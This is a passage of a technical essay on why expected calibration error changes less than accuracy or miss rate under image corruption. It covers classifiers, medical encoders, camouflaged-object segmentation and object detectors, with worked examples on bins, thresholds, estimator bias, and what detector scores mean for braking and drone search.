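| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption increased, whichever method the researchers used. That fits the omission explanation, but the first two rows show that a classifier's accuracy doesn't determine its ECE, even though every error counts toward it. Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest score, so it leaves a network's accuracy unchanged, yet it cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half.

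Temperature scaling helped less under the most severe corruption, as corrections fitted to clean images usually do. Ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong corruption. Ovadia and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families. They found that the 2017 conclusion of Guo and colleagues, that miscalibration gets worse even as classification error falls, no longer held in general. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, both recent designs at the time, were among the most accurate models and the best calibrated.

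On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted version of ImageNet, classification error and expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with the severity of the corruption. For the three best model families, however, ECE changed much less than classification error. Minderer and colleagues judge that some recent models lose calibration so slowly that their loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

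This gap is much like the one seen in detectors, but here the calculation included every image. Since ECE stayed fairly small, the inequality implies that mean confidence stayed close to accuracy as accuracy fell. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot with little change in ECE even when no inputs are omitted.

Minderer and colleagues also found that, for some families, a power law, $y=ax^k$, describes the relationship between classification error ($x$) and ECE ($y$) well. With the invented values $a=0.25$ and $k=2$, doubling the classification error from 0.2 to 0.4 quadruples ECE from 0.01 to 0.04. Classification error rises by 20 percentage points and ECE by 3. The two measures can therefore follow an exact rule while changing by different amounts and in different proportions. They are proportional only if $k=1$.

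### Underconfident classifiers

One family in that study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, became better calibrated as corruption got worse. It was underconfident on clean images, so as corruption lowered its accuracy, the accuracy moved closer to its confidence scores. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the underconfidence came from label smoothing, a training technique that sets the target probability of the right label slightly below 1. After temperature scaling on clean images removed the underconfidence, this family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for all the other families.

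In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same pattern in three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On clean ImageNet images, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. As corruption increased, every model lost accuracy, but ECE rose for the three older designs in the study and fell for the three newer ones.

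The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. Every model made more errors there, but ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Hekler and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the 2021 findings, although Minderer and colleagues had already described the mechanism. The improvement also depends on not correcting the clean-image error. At the two highest severities, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

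When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE and classification error rose together again. They think training on vast numbers of similar photographs, rather than the design of the networks, produced the pattern on ImageNet. So for a classifier too, whether ECE rises or falls depends on its scores before the images are corrupted.

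### When wrong answers keep high scores

The closest link between accuracy and calibration comes from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. The table gives the mean accuracy over all encoders and four datasets, with the ECE of individual encoders where the spread is large.

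| Condition | Mean accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | about 0.04 on average |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | below 0.2 for 13 of 16 encoders |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | above 0.2 for 15 of 16 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | from 0.32 to 0.82 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | above 0.6 for 7 of 16 |

At level 5, cloud covers the whole image. A calibrated classifier with an accuracy of 0.15 would have a mean confidence of 0.15, but two of the encoders, Clay and TerraMind, had an ECE of about 0.7. Since almost all the models were overconfident, their mean confidence must have been about 0.7 or more.

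The AegisBench detectors failed just as badly in the darkest drone photographs, but they kept no boxes there, so there were no scores to include in ECE. A classifier, however, must label every cloud-covered image, so if it gets the label wrong and its score stays high, the error contributes to ECE.

Lehmann and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the high scores. Encoders pretrained on satellite images produce descriptions that change less under corruption than those from encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. The classifier's confidence then changes little, although the descriptions lose just as much of the information the classifier needs. The evidence for this explanation is correlational.

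### Medical images and a correlation of 0.63

*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pretrained encoders on skin lesion photographs (ISIC), retinal photographs (APTOS) and chest X-rays (CheXpert). Two encoders, both pretrained on chest X-rays, have no results for the retinal photographs, which leaves 43 pairs of encoder and dataset. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output and corrupted the test images with blur, JPEG compression, low contrast, noise and cropping.

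The main measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a given disease, it is the chance that a random image showing the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over the 43 pairs, the loss of AUROC under corruption correlated with the rise in ECE ($r=0.63$).

Some encoders kept ranking images well, but their probabilities became much less calibrated. On skin lesions, MedGemma and MedSigLIP kept a high AUROC, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On retinal photographs, LLaVA-Med's ECE rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038.

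A correlation of 0.63 means that encoders that lose more AUROC also tend to lose more calibration. Its square is 0.40, so a straight line through the 43 points would account for about 40% of the variation in ECE. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.41 to 0.78, but the same encoders and datasets appear many times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

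The correlation does not show how much ECE rises for each point of AUROC lost, since $r$ could be the same whether the rise is 0.1 points or 1 point. It also does not show that the two changes are proportional. Suppose three encoders lose 1, 2 and 3 points of AUROC, while their ECE rises by 11, 12 and 13 points. The correlation is 1, but the third encoder loses three times as much AUROC as the first, while its rise in ECE is only about 18% larger.

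It also compares different encoders rather than tracking one encoder as its images get worse. Part of the correlation may come from differences between the datasets, such as the small changes in ECE on chest X-rays.

ECE can change without AUROC changing, because AUROC, like LAMR and AP, depends only on the order of the scores. In six tests of recalibration, Lin and colleagues reduced ECE by 54% to 77% with almost no change in AUROC. A corruption could raise ECE in the same way, by shifting all the scores while keeping their order. The two measures would then diverge for a reason unrelated to missing answers. Accuracy is a better measure for testing the omission explanation, because the inequality at the start of this section ties it directly to ECE.

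### Camouflaged objects

Segmentation is closer to detection than classification is, because the model has to find an object in an image that is mostly background. But a segmentation model scores every pixel, so a missed object still counts toward the calibration error. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests models that find camouflaged animals, such as insects on tree bark, by applying eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 images.

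The main score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted region $P$ overlaps the real one $G$:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. The next table compares results on clean images with the average over all 40 corrupted conditions. The number in brackets is the corrupted value divided by the clean one.

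| Model | Dice | Change | ECE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 to 0.644 | −0.090 (0.88) | 0.024 to 0.039 | +0.015 (1.6) |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 to 0.593 | −0.106 (0.85) | 0.026 to 0.037 | +0.011 (1.4) |
| PFNet | 0.681 to 0.573 | −0.108 (0.84) | 0.031 to 0.042 | +0.011 (1.4) |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 to 0.632 | −0.053 (0.92) | 0.029 to 0.035 | +0.006 (1.2) |

In every row, ECE changed by far fewer points than Dice but by a larger proportion. SINet-v2 lost less Dice than ZoomNet or PFNet, but its ECE rose more.

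RobustCODLite, Sayem's own model, was the steadiest on both. But it was trained on the same eight types of corruption used to test it, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule forbids, so its advantage might not carry over to types it wasn't trained on.

The averages include several corruptions that did almost no harm. SINet-v2's Dice was about 0.73 under fog, lower brightness and lower contrast, almost the same as on clean images, but 0.549 under motion blur. Sayem reports ECE only as an average over all corruptions. If ECE also stayed at its clean value of 0.024 under those three, it must have averaged 0.048, twice as high, under the other five. Dice averaged 0.593 over the same five, 19% lower than on clean images.

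### How easy background pixels hold ECE down

Most pixels in these images are background that the model recognises easily, so their scores are close to the truth. ECE averages over all pixels, so these pixels bring it closer to 0.

The mean absolute error (MAE), which Sayem also reports, sets a limit on this average. It is the average difference between a pixel's predicted probability of belonging to the object and the truth, which is 0 or 1. Take a pixel with a predicted probability of 0.3, so that the model calls it background with a confidence of 0.7. If it is background, the absolute error is 0.3, and so is the gap between its confidence of 0.7 and its correctness of 1. If it belongs to the object, both are 0.7. The two quantities are always equal for a single pixel, and grouping pixels into bins can only make gaps cancel. Over the same pixels,

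$$\mathrm{ECE}\le\mathrm{MAE}$$

SINet-v2's MAE was 0.037 on clean images and 0.057 on corrupted ones. ECE can't exceed MAE, so its ECE on corrupted images could be at most 0.057, however badly calibrated the pixels near the animal were. ECE could therefore rise by at most 0.033 from its clean value of 0.024, while Dice fell by 0.090.

The limit also holds for an object that the model misses completely. Suppose an insect covers 5% of an image, and the model labels every pixel as background with a confidence of 0.98. It labels 95% of the pixels correctly, so ECE is 0.03. If its confidence were 0.95, ECE would be 0, which is perfect calibration, even though the model missed the insect. Measured only on the insect's pixels, the calibration error would be 0.98 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

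A missed object therefore counts toward a segmentation model's ECE, but only in proportion to its area. An insect that covers 5% of the image can contribute at most 0.05, even if the model is certain it isn't there. A distant pedestrian would cover much less.

Easy pixels dilute absolute changes in ECE more than relative ones. Suppose 90% of the pixels are easy and perfectly calibrated, and the other 10% are hard and fall into separate bins. If the calibration error of the hard pixels rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the overall ECE rises from 0.020 to 0.035. The overall increase is a tenth as large in points, but both figures rise by 75%. If the easy pixels also had a constant error of 0.01, the overall ECE would rise from 0.029 to 0.044, or 52%. Dilution can therefore explain why ECE rose by only one or two points in the COD10K-C results, but not why it rose by a larger percentage than Dice fell.

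Some segmentation tasks have less easy background. Lehmann and colleagues also tested their encoders on labelling features such as land cover, fields and buildings in satellite images. For two of the worst-affected encoders, the strongest motion blur multiplied the ECE over pixels by about 5.3. The factors in COD10K-C were only 1.2 to 1.6, but those are averages over mild and severe corruption.

### Omission as a cause

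Calibration error and accuracy often diverge in classifiers, which score every input, so the omission of missed objects can't be the only cause of divergence. Minderer and colleagues found small changes in expected calibration error (ECE) alongside large losses of accuracy, and Hekler and colleagues found changes in opposite directions. Confidence scores that fall with accuracy, or that start too low, are enough to produce both results.

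A classifier scores every input, so if its ECE stays near 0 as its accuracy falls, its mean confidence must fall too, and a user could in principle notice the decline from its scores. But a corruption that removes a detector's boxes evenly from every bin changes neither its ECE nor its mean confidence, so a user might not be able to tell from the lamp-post camera's scores that it misses people at dusk.

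Comparing tasks can't show how much of the gap in detectors comes from omission. The studies measure performance by accuracy, AUROC or Dice, none of which is a miss rate. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, while a segmentation model mostly identifies background pixels. The networks, their training and the severity of the corruptions also differ. Any of these differences could make ECE change more or less.

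A better test would use the same objects and images throughout. Researchers could cut out every annotated pedestrian from clean and corrupted street scenes and have the detector's classification layer score each cut-out. Every pedestrian would then have a score, and researchers could compare the resulting change in calibration error with the change for the boxes the detector reports on its own. None of the studies discussed here did this.

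Huseljic and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of missed objects. They calculated two calibration errors for the same detectors, one that counts missed objects and one that leaves them out. On the shifted traffic images, the error that counts them rose more for both DETR and Faster R-CNN, as expected if the omission explanation is right. But the error that leaves them out also treats classes separately, so the whole difference can't be attributed to missed objects.

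## How thresholds, bins and units change the comparison

Like Huseljic and colleagues' two calibration errors, every published ECE depends on the evaluator's choices. The evaluator decides which detections to include, how to group them into bins and how to express the change. Some of these choices could by themselves make ECE seem to change less than the miss rate.

### Two measures on two sets of boxes

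In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) object to the usual way of testing calibration and accuracy together. Most studies compute D-ECE only over detections that score at least 0.30, but compute AP over the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image, however low their scores. If fog lowers a correct box's score from 0.9 to 0.2, the box drops out of D-ECE but still counts towards AP. Kuzucu and colleagues include Munir and colleagues' 2022 study among those that do this, so its D-ECE and AP results for fog probably cover different sets of boxes.

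Changing the cut-off can reverse the ranking of detectors and calibration methods. Of five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested on COCO, Rank & Sort R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Cal-DETR, which adjusts calibration during training, did better than simple temperature scaling at 0.30 and worse at every other cut-off.

A shared cut-off also distorts AP. When only boxes scoring above 0.50 counted, Rank & Sort R-CNN appeared about 20 AP points better than another detector, ATSS, mostly because it gives higher scores. The difference in accuracy almost disappeared when each detector had a threshold suited to its own scores.

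Their remedy is to choose a threshold for each detector and class on clean validation images, then compute both measures on the boxes above it. The calibration measure builds on the localisation-aware ECE of Oksuz and colleagues. For $K$ object classes,

$$\mathrm{LaECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m^c|}{n^c}\,\bigl|\mathrm{prec}(B_m^c)\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}(B_m^c)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m^c)\bigr|$$

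Here $B_m^c$ is the set of detections of class $c$ in bin $m$, $n^c$ is the number of detections of that class, and $\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}$ is the average IoU of the correct boxes. If the required IoU is 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.48 counts as completely wrong. Kuzucu and colleagues think this throws away useful information, so they lower the required IoU to 0. The product then becomes the average IoU of all boxes in the bin, where a box that matches nothing counts as 0. They call the result LaECE₀.

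The accuracy measure is Oksuz and colleagues' LRP error, which rises with false boxes, missed objects and poorly fitting boxes. When the required IoU is 0, each correct box adds 1 minus its IoU to the error's numerator.

Suppose the lamp-post camera keeps eight boxes at noon, and six of them match one of the ten pedestrians with an average IoU of 0.75. LRP is (2 + 4 + 1.5)/12, or 0.63. At dusk it keeps four boxes, three of which match equally well, so LRP rises to (1 + 7 + 0.75)/11, or 0.80. The average IoU over all kept boxes is 0.56 both times, so if the scores also stay the same and fall into one bin, LaECE₀ doesn't change.

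The next table gives Kuzucu and colleagues' results for Deformable DETR without recalibration, in percent. Results for the corrupted sets are averages over 15 types of corruption at the three milder severities, and those for the foggy set are averages over three densities of fog. LaACE₀ is the average difference between each box's score and its IoU, calculated without bins.

| Test images | LaECE₀ | LaACE₀ | LRP |
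|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clean | 20.3 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 25.6 | 80.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 22.3 | 69.4 |
| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 28.7 | 71.5 |
| Objects365 photographs | 16.4 | 35.8 | 72.0 |

Corruption raised LRP by 23 points on Cityscapes and 14 on COCO, but raised LaECE₀ by only one or two. Because both measures use the same boxes here, the mismatch that Kuzucu and colleagues criticise can't be the main cause of this difference.

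Their way of averaging over classes may still keep the calibration error low. If the detector keeps no boxes of some class, LaECE₀ is undefined for that class, and they leave it out of the average. If corruption left no bicycle detections on Cityscapes, LaECE₀ would be an average over the other seven classes, while LRP would count every missed bicycle.

LaECE₀ also changes what a score means. A score of 0.6 should now equal a box's expected overlap with an object, rather than the share of boxes that are right. On clean Cityscapes images, with a cut-off of 0.30, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 3.2% and an ordinary LaECE of 20.8%. Recalibrating it for LaECE raised its D-ECE to 14.2%. The operator of the lamp-post camera wants to know whether someone is there, and so would still want D-ECE on the kept detections.

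Kuzucu and colleagues also warn against averaging D-ECE over several IoU requirements, as COCO does with AP. If a set of boxes all have an IoU of 0.60 and a score of $s$, they all count as correct at a required IoU of 0.50, and the error is $1-s$. At 0.75 they all count as wrong, and the error is $s$. The average of the two errors is 0.5 whatever the value of $s$, so changing the scores of these boxes does not change the result.

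### Few detections raise the measured ECE

Corruption also reduces the number of boxes from which an evaluator can estimate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated detector has a measured ECE above 0, as the earlier example with eight detections showed, because chance deviations in the bins add up instead of averaging out. For a perfectly calibrated detector with a share $w_m$ of its $n$ detections in bin $m$, at a precision of $p_m$, the expected value is roughly

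$$\text{expected ECE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{w_m\,p_m(1-p_m)}$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector's kept detections have scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the evaluator uses ten bins, each 0.05 wide. The measured ECE averages 0.010 with 10,000 detections and 0.10 with 100. A corruption that removed 99% of the boxes evenly would therefore raise the measured ECE tenfold without changing the detector's real calibration.

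Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They used a squared version of ECE, which gives large gaps more weight. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and even with 5,000 predictions the estimate could be two percentage points too high. Their method needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, it reliably detected only errors above 10%.

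This bias can't explain why ECE changes less than the miss rate, because losing boxes raises the measured ECE. Correcting for it would usually make the rise in ECE even smaller. But a small test set can hide a real change in calibration. If the detector with 100 boxes were overconfident by 0.01 in every bin, its measured ECE would average about 0.10. Tripling the overconfidence to 0.03 would raise that average only to about 0.11.

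Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that each hold the same number of predictions, which gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also propose increasing the number of bins as long as precision keeps rising from each bin to the next. This relies on higher scores being more reliable. They assume that any shift between datasets is negligible, which might not be true for images with fog or glare.

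*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method fits a recalibration function on part of the data and measures how much it improves the predictions on the rest. No function can remove more calibration error than the predictions contain, so on average the estimate is at or below the true value. The method was tested on classifiers, but the same mathematics applies to detections scored as right or wrong. When detections are few, this estimate and the binned ECE tend to err in opposite directions, so an evaluator could report both.

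### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Bins can also make ECE too low. Kuzucu and colleagues show that correct and wrong boxes enter a bin's sum with opposite signs, so they can cancel. Some of this cancellation is intended: if 80 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.8 are right, the sum should be 0. But suppose 50 of those boxes are around nearby pedestrians, of which 48 are right, and 50 are around distant ones, of which 32 are right. Precision is still 0.8 and the gap is still 0, although the scores are 0.16 too low for the nearby boxes and 0.16 too high for the distant ones. Narrower confidence bins wouldn't separate the two groups, because all the scores are equal, but bins over box size, like those of Küppers and colleagues, would.

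When the scores differ, bin width matters. In the earlier model of fading objects, with an object mean of 2, moderate scores were too low and high scores too high. Very narrow bins gave an ECE of 0.061. In a single bin from 0.5 to 1, these errors would partly cancel, and the ECE would be only 0.033, the difference between the overall precision of 0.850 and the mean confidence of 0.817.

When Kuzucu and colleagues increased the number of bins for Deformable DETR on clean COCO images from 25 to 12,800, LaECE₀ rose from 12.7% towards the LaACE₀ of 27.1%, which is the value with one box per bin. On Cityscapes, corruption raised LaECE₀ by 1.1 points but lowered LaACE₀ by 0.4, so whether calibration appears to get worse depends on the grouping. More bins are not always better, though. With one detection per bin, ordinary D-ECE would be 0.32 for a perfectly calibrated detector whose scores were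 all 0.8.

A low ECE also doesn't show that the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence that a model stated in words when answering questions about images, which hardly varied, with a confidence signal from its internal probabilities. On clean images their reliability diagrams looked the same, but the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.92 for the internal signal and 0.49 for the stated one, which is no better than guessing.

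Boxes with very low scores, like the one-pixel dummy boxes described earlier, can also hide a loss of calibration. In the three-bin example, corruption cut the kept detections from 900 to 450 and raised their ECE from 0.039 to 0.070. Suppose the raw output also contains 10,000 boxes with a score of 0.02, of which 2% are right, both before and after corruption. ECE over the raw output then falls slightly, from 35/10,900 (0.0032) on clean images to 31.5/10,450 (0.0030) on corrupted ones, even though the kept boxes have become clearly less reliable.

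### Telling overconfidence from underconfidence

Even with the right boxes and sensible bins, ECE can stay the same when a detector goes from overconfident to underconfident. Suppose the lamp-post camera's boxes have a mean score of 0.80 at noon and 0.60 at dusk, with a precision of 0.70 both times, and all the scores fall in one bin each time. ECE is 0.10 in both cases, but the operator would have to lower the scores at noon and raise them at dusk. Munir and colleagues' Faster R-CNN had a D-ECE of 16.2% on Cityscapes and 16.3% on BDD100K, and those two figures alone can't rule out a similar switch.

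*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a switch in language models, which tended to be underconfident on easy versions of a task and became more overconfident as it got harder. The study measured this by subtracting accuracy from mean confidence. For a detector, the same signed gap is mean confidence minus precision, which is +0.10 at noon and −0.10 at dusk in the example.

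A signed gap can understate miscalibration because errors of opposite sign in different bins cancel. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, simulated 10,000 predictions with noise that made low scores too low and high scores too high. ECE was 0.170, but the signed version was 0.0035.

They propose a measure called the entropic calibration difference (ECD), adapted from a check that engineers use on systems for tracking moving targets. With $s_i$ for the score and $z_i$ equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the two-class version is

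$$\mathrm{ECD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-z_i)\,\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}$$

A positive value means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. A wrong box with a score of 0.9 adds 1.98 to the sum, and a correct one subtracts 0.22, so the sum is zero if nine in ten of these boxes are right. Sumler and colleagues want overconfidence to count for more because they consider a confident wrong answer more dangerous than a hesitant right one.

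For a group of boxes with the same score $s$ and a precision of $p$, the extra penalty averages $(s-p)\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. At a score of 0.9, a precision of 0.8 gives +0.22 and a precision of 1 gives −0.22, so gaps of equal size count equally in either direction. The formula gives more weight to extreme scores. A gap of 0.1 counts about eleven times as much at a score of 0.99 as at 0.6, and at 0.99 a large gap can only be overconfidence because precision cannot exceed 1.

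ECD has three drawbacks for detectors. It is 0 whenever every score is 0.5, whatever the precision. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel. And the logarithm is negative for scores below 0.5, which reverses the sign. For example, boxes with a score of 0.3 and a precision of 0.1 are overconfident as detections but get −0.17. The formula was made for a classifier that chooses between two classes, where a score of 0.3 for one class means a score of 0.7 for the other. An operating threshold above 0.5 avoids the reversal.

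In a later version of the paper, Sumler and colleagues tested ECD on ordinary classifiers, but not on detectors. One classifier predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. That classifier's ECE of 0.035 was within the range that chance would produce in a perfectly calibrated model, but its ECD of 0.042 was above the corresponding limit of 0.024. They attribute the excess to overconfidence at high scores.

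Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately is safer. The evaluator adds up the weighted gaps of the bins where confidence is above precision, then does the same for the bins where it is below. The two parts sum to ECE, and their difference is the signed gap. In the model of fading objects, the overconfident part is 0.014 and the underconfident part is 0.047, which gives an ECE of 0.061. Berta and colleagues prove that a similar split is possible without bins.

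Comparing ECE with the signed gap between accuracy and mean confidence also shows whether errors in different bins cancel out. If ECE is larger than the size of the gap, some bins must be overconfident and others underconfident. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) examined a decision model that was right 76.7% of the time with a mean confidence of 55.3%. Every bin was underconfident, so ECE equalled the size of the gap, 0.214, with 10, 15 or 20 bins.

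### Points and ratios

Suppose the camera's ECE rises from 0.02 at noon to 0.04 at dusk, while its miss rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40. ECE has risen by two percentage points and the miss rate by twenty, but both have doubled, so ECE changes less only if the change is measured in percentage points.

The ratio also depends on whether one uses recall or miss rate. In this example, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60, a loss of 25%, so a doubling of ECE looks larger. But miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, also doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40.

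Percentages make falls and rises hard to compare, because a fall can't exceed 100% and a rise can. In Cygert's test on corrupted Cityscapes images, mAP fell by 73% and ECE rose by 71%, but mAP changed by a factor of 3.6 and ECE by a factor of 1.7.

A low starting value also inflates the ratio. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated Deformable DETR on clean Cityscapes images with isotonic regression. Corruption then raised its LaECE₀ from 9.0% to 16.4%, a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of 1.05 without recalibration. The recalibrated detector was still better calibrated on corrupted images, and LRP was almost the same for both, even though the ratio alone would make the recalibrated detector seem more fragile.

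Counting boxes and people puts both measures on a common scale. In the three-bin example, the scores of the 900 clean detections imply 775 correct boxes, but 740 are correct, a shortfall of 35. On corrupted images, the scores imply 337.5 correct boxes, but 306 are correct, a shortfall of 31.5. The shortfall fell slightly even though ECE nearly doubled, because there were half as many boxes. The number of missed pedestrians rose from 260 to 694.

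### A fair comparison

An evaluator who wants to know how corruption affects both measures could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the operating threshold on clean validation images from the same source as the test images, then freeze it. The source matters: when Kuzucu and colleagues set up Deformable DETR's thresholds and temperature scaling on another dataset, its LRP on clean COCO images was 61.5% instead of 57.3%.
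2. Run the detector on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. Compute ECE, precision and miss rate from the same kept detections, after the removal of duplicates. Report the number of detections and objects, and name any class with no detections left.
3. Estimate how much of each ECE is chance. One way is to mark each box as right or wrong at random, using its score as the probability, and recompute ECE many times. Another is to compute the clean ECE on random samples as small as the corrupted set.
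4. Give confidence intervals by resampling whole images, with the clean and corrupted versions of each image kept together. Boxes in the same image aren't independent. Resampling shows the spread of an estimate but doesn't remove its upward bias, so it can't replace the previous step.
5. Report the signed gap and the overconfident and underconfident parts, ideally also by box size. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), an overall gap of +0.027 concealed a contribution of +0.057 from one group of decisions.
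6. Report every change both in points and as a ratio, for the miss rate as well as for ECE.

In the three-bin example, the miss rate rises by 43 points, a factor of 2.7, and ECE rises by 3 points, a factor of 1.8. All the bins are overconfident, so ECE equals the signed gap in both conditions. If the boxes and pedestrians were independent, the 95% intervals in a test with 1,000 pedestrians would run from about 39 to 47 points for the rise in miss rate and from about −1.5 to +7.7 points for the rise in the signed gap. The test would therefore establish that misses had increased, but not whether calibration had got worse.

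## What detector confidence can be trusted for in deployment

When a detector reports a box, the deployed system can use the score to judge how likely the box is to be right. When the detector reports no box, the system will usually act as though nothing is there. An ECE that stays small in fog supports relying on the scores of reported boxes, at least in the kind of fog used in testing. It doesn't support assuming that nothing is there when the detector reports no box, because ECE leaves out missed objects.

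### When a car should brake for a box

Suppose a car's detector reports a pedestrian ahead with a score of 0.10. Braking for nothing costs an unnecessary slowdown, while failing to brake for a real pedestrian could cost a life. Taylor and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off with a single number, $\lambda$, the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one miss. If the box is right with probability $p$, braking has an expected cost of $1-p$ false alarms and ignoring the box has an expected cost of $\lambda p$. Braking is the better choice when

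$$1-p\le\lambda p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose ignoring a real obstacle is 20 times as bad as braking for a false detection ($\lambda=20$). The car should then brake when the probability that a box is correct exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048. If a box scores 0.10 and the score is calibrated, the expected loss is 0.90 from braking and 2 from ignoring the box, so the car should brake. If only 4% of boxes with this score are correct, the expected loss is 0.96 from braking and 0.80 from ignoring the box. The car should then ignore the box, but it brakes because the score is above the cut-off.

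This rule also limits the harm that miscalibrated scores can do. A car that treats the score $s$ as the probability $p$ makes the wrong choice only if the cut-off $c=1/(1+\lambda)$ lies between the two. The wrong choice then costs $(1+\lambda)|p-c|$ more than the right one, which is at most $(1+\lambda)|p-s|$. If the bins are so narrow that all boxes in a bin have the same score, averaging over the reported boxes gives

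$$\text{extra cost per box}\le(1+\lambda)\times\mathrm{ECE}$$

In the earlier example, corruption cut detections from 900 to 450 and raised ECE from 0.039 to 0.070. With $\lambda=20$, the loss from trusting the scores is equivalent to at most 735 false alarms on the clean images and about 660 on the corrupted ones. ECE does not limit the loss from missed pedestrians, which count as 20 false alarms each, for a total of 5,200 on the clean images and 13,880 on the corrupted ones.

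The limit also holds only where someone has measured ECE. Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate $p$ for every box that a YOLOv8x detector reports, using the detector's class probabilities, the size and position of the box, and its overlap with stronger boxes. They fitted the model on 21,831 images from BDD100K. On other BDD100K images, its ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. Easy cases may partly explain this, because the detector reported about 150 boxes per training image, most of which must have been wrong.

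The tests also included DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In fog, 17% of the boxes with a predicted probability near 9.1% were correct. The cut-off for $\lambda=10$ is 9.1%, so a car using it would have ignored some boxes that were worth braking for.

### An empty frame from a search drone

Now suppose a search team thinks there is an even chance that a missing person is somewhere in a valley. A drone photographs the whole valley, and its detector reports no boxes. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the person was there before the search, and $m$ the probability that the detector misses a person who is there. If false boxes are equally likely either way, Bayes' theorem gives

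$$P(\text{person is there}\mid\text{no boxes})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+1-\pi}$$

A frame with no detections has no confidence score, so the formula doesn't use one. Its result depends on the miss rate in the conditions of that flight. The table applies the formula to the recall that Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured for YOLOv11 on the SARD drone photographs at the strongest level of each corruption.

| Condition | Recall | Chance that the person is there after an empty search |
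|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.891 | 10% |
| Rain | 0.855 | 13% |
| Smoke | 0.391 | 38% |
| Dust | 0.058 | 49% |
| Low light | 0.000 | 50% |

In low light, the team learns nothing from the flight. A second flight helps only if it can find someone the first one missed. If the misses were independent, a second empty search in smoke would lower the 38% to 27%, but the same smoke still covers the same person, so the real drop is probably smaller.

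Vinaykumar and Kamasani argue that a human operator can't make up for missed detections, because a frame with no detections contains no visible mistake to correct. They conclude that a system should not be the main search method in conditions where its recall is near zero, and that operators should know which conditions those are.

Their choice of threshold probably doesn't suit a real search either. They picked each threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on clean validation images. At the threshold with the highest F1, a box that only just passes has a probability of F1/2 of being correct, which corresponds to $\lambda=2/\mathrm{F1}-1$. Faster R-CNN had a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.879 on clean SARD test images, so its F1 was 0.92 and $\lambda$ was about 1.2. Its threshold therefore suits a search in which missing a person is hardly worse than a false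 alarm. A search team would presumably choose a much lower threshold, though that would not have helped in the darkest images, where the detectors produced almost no correct boxes at any score.

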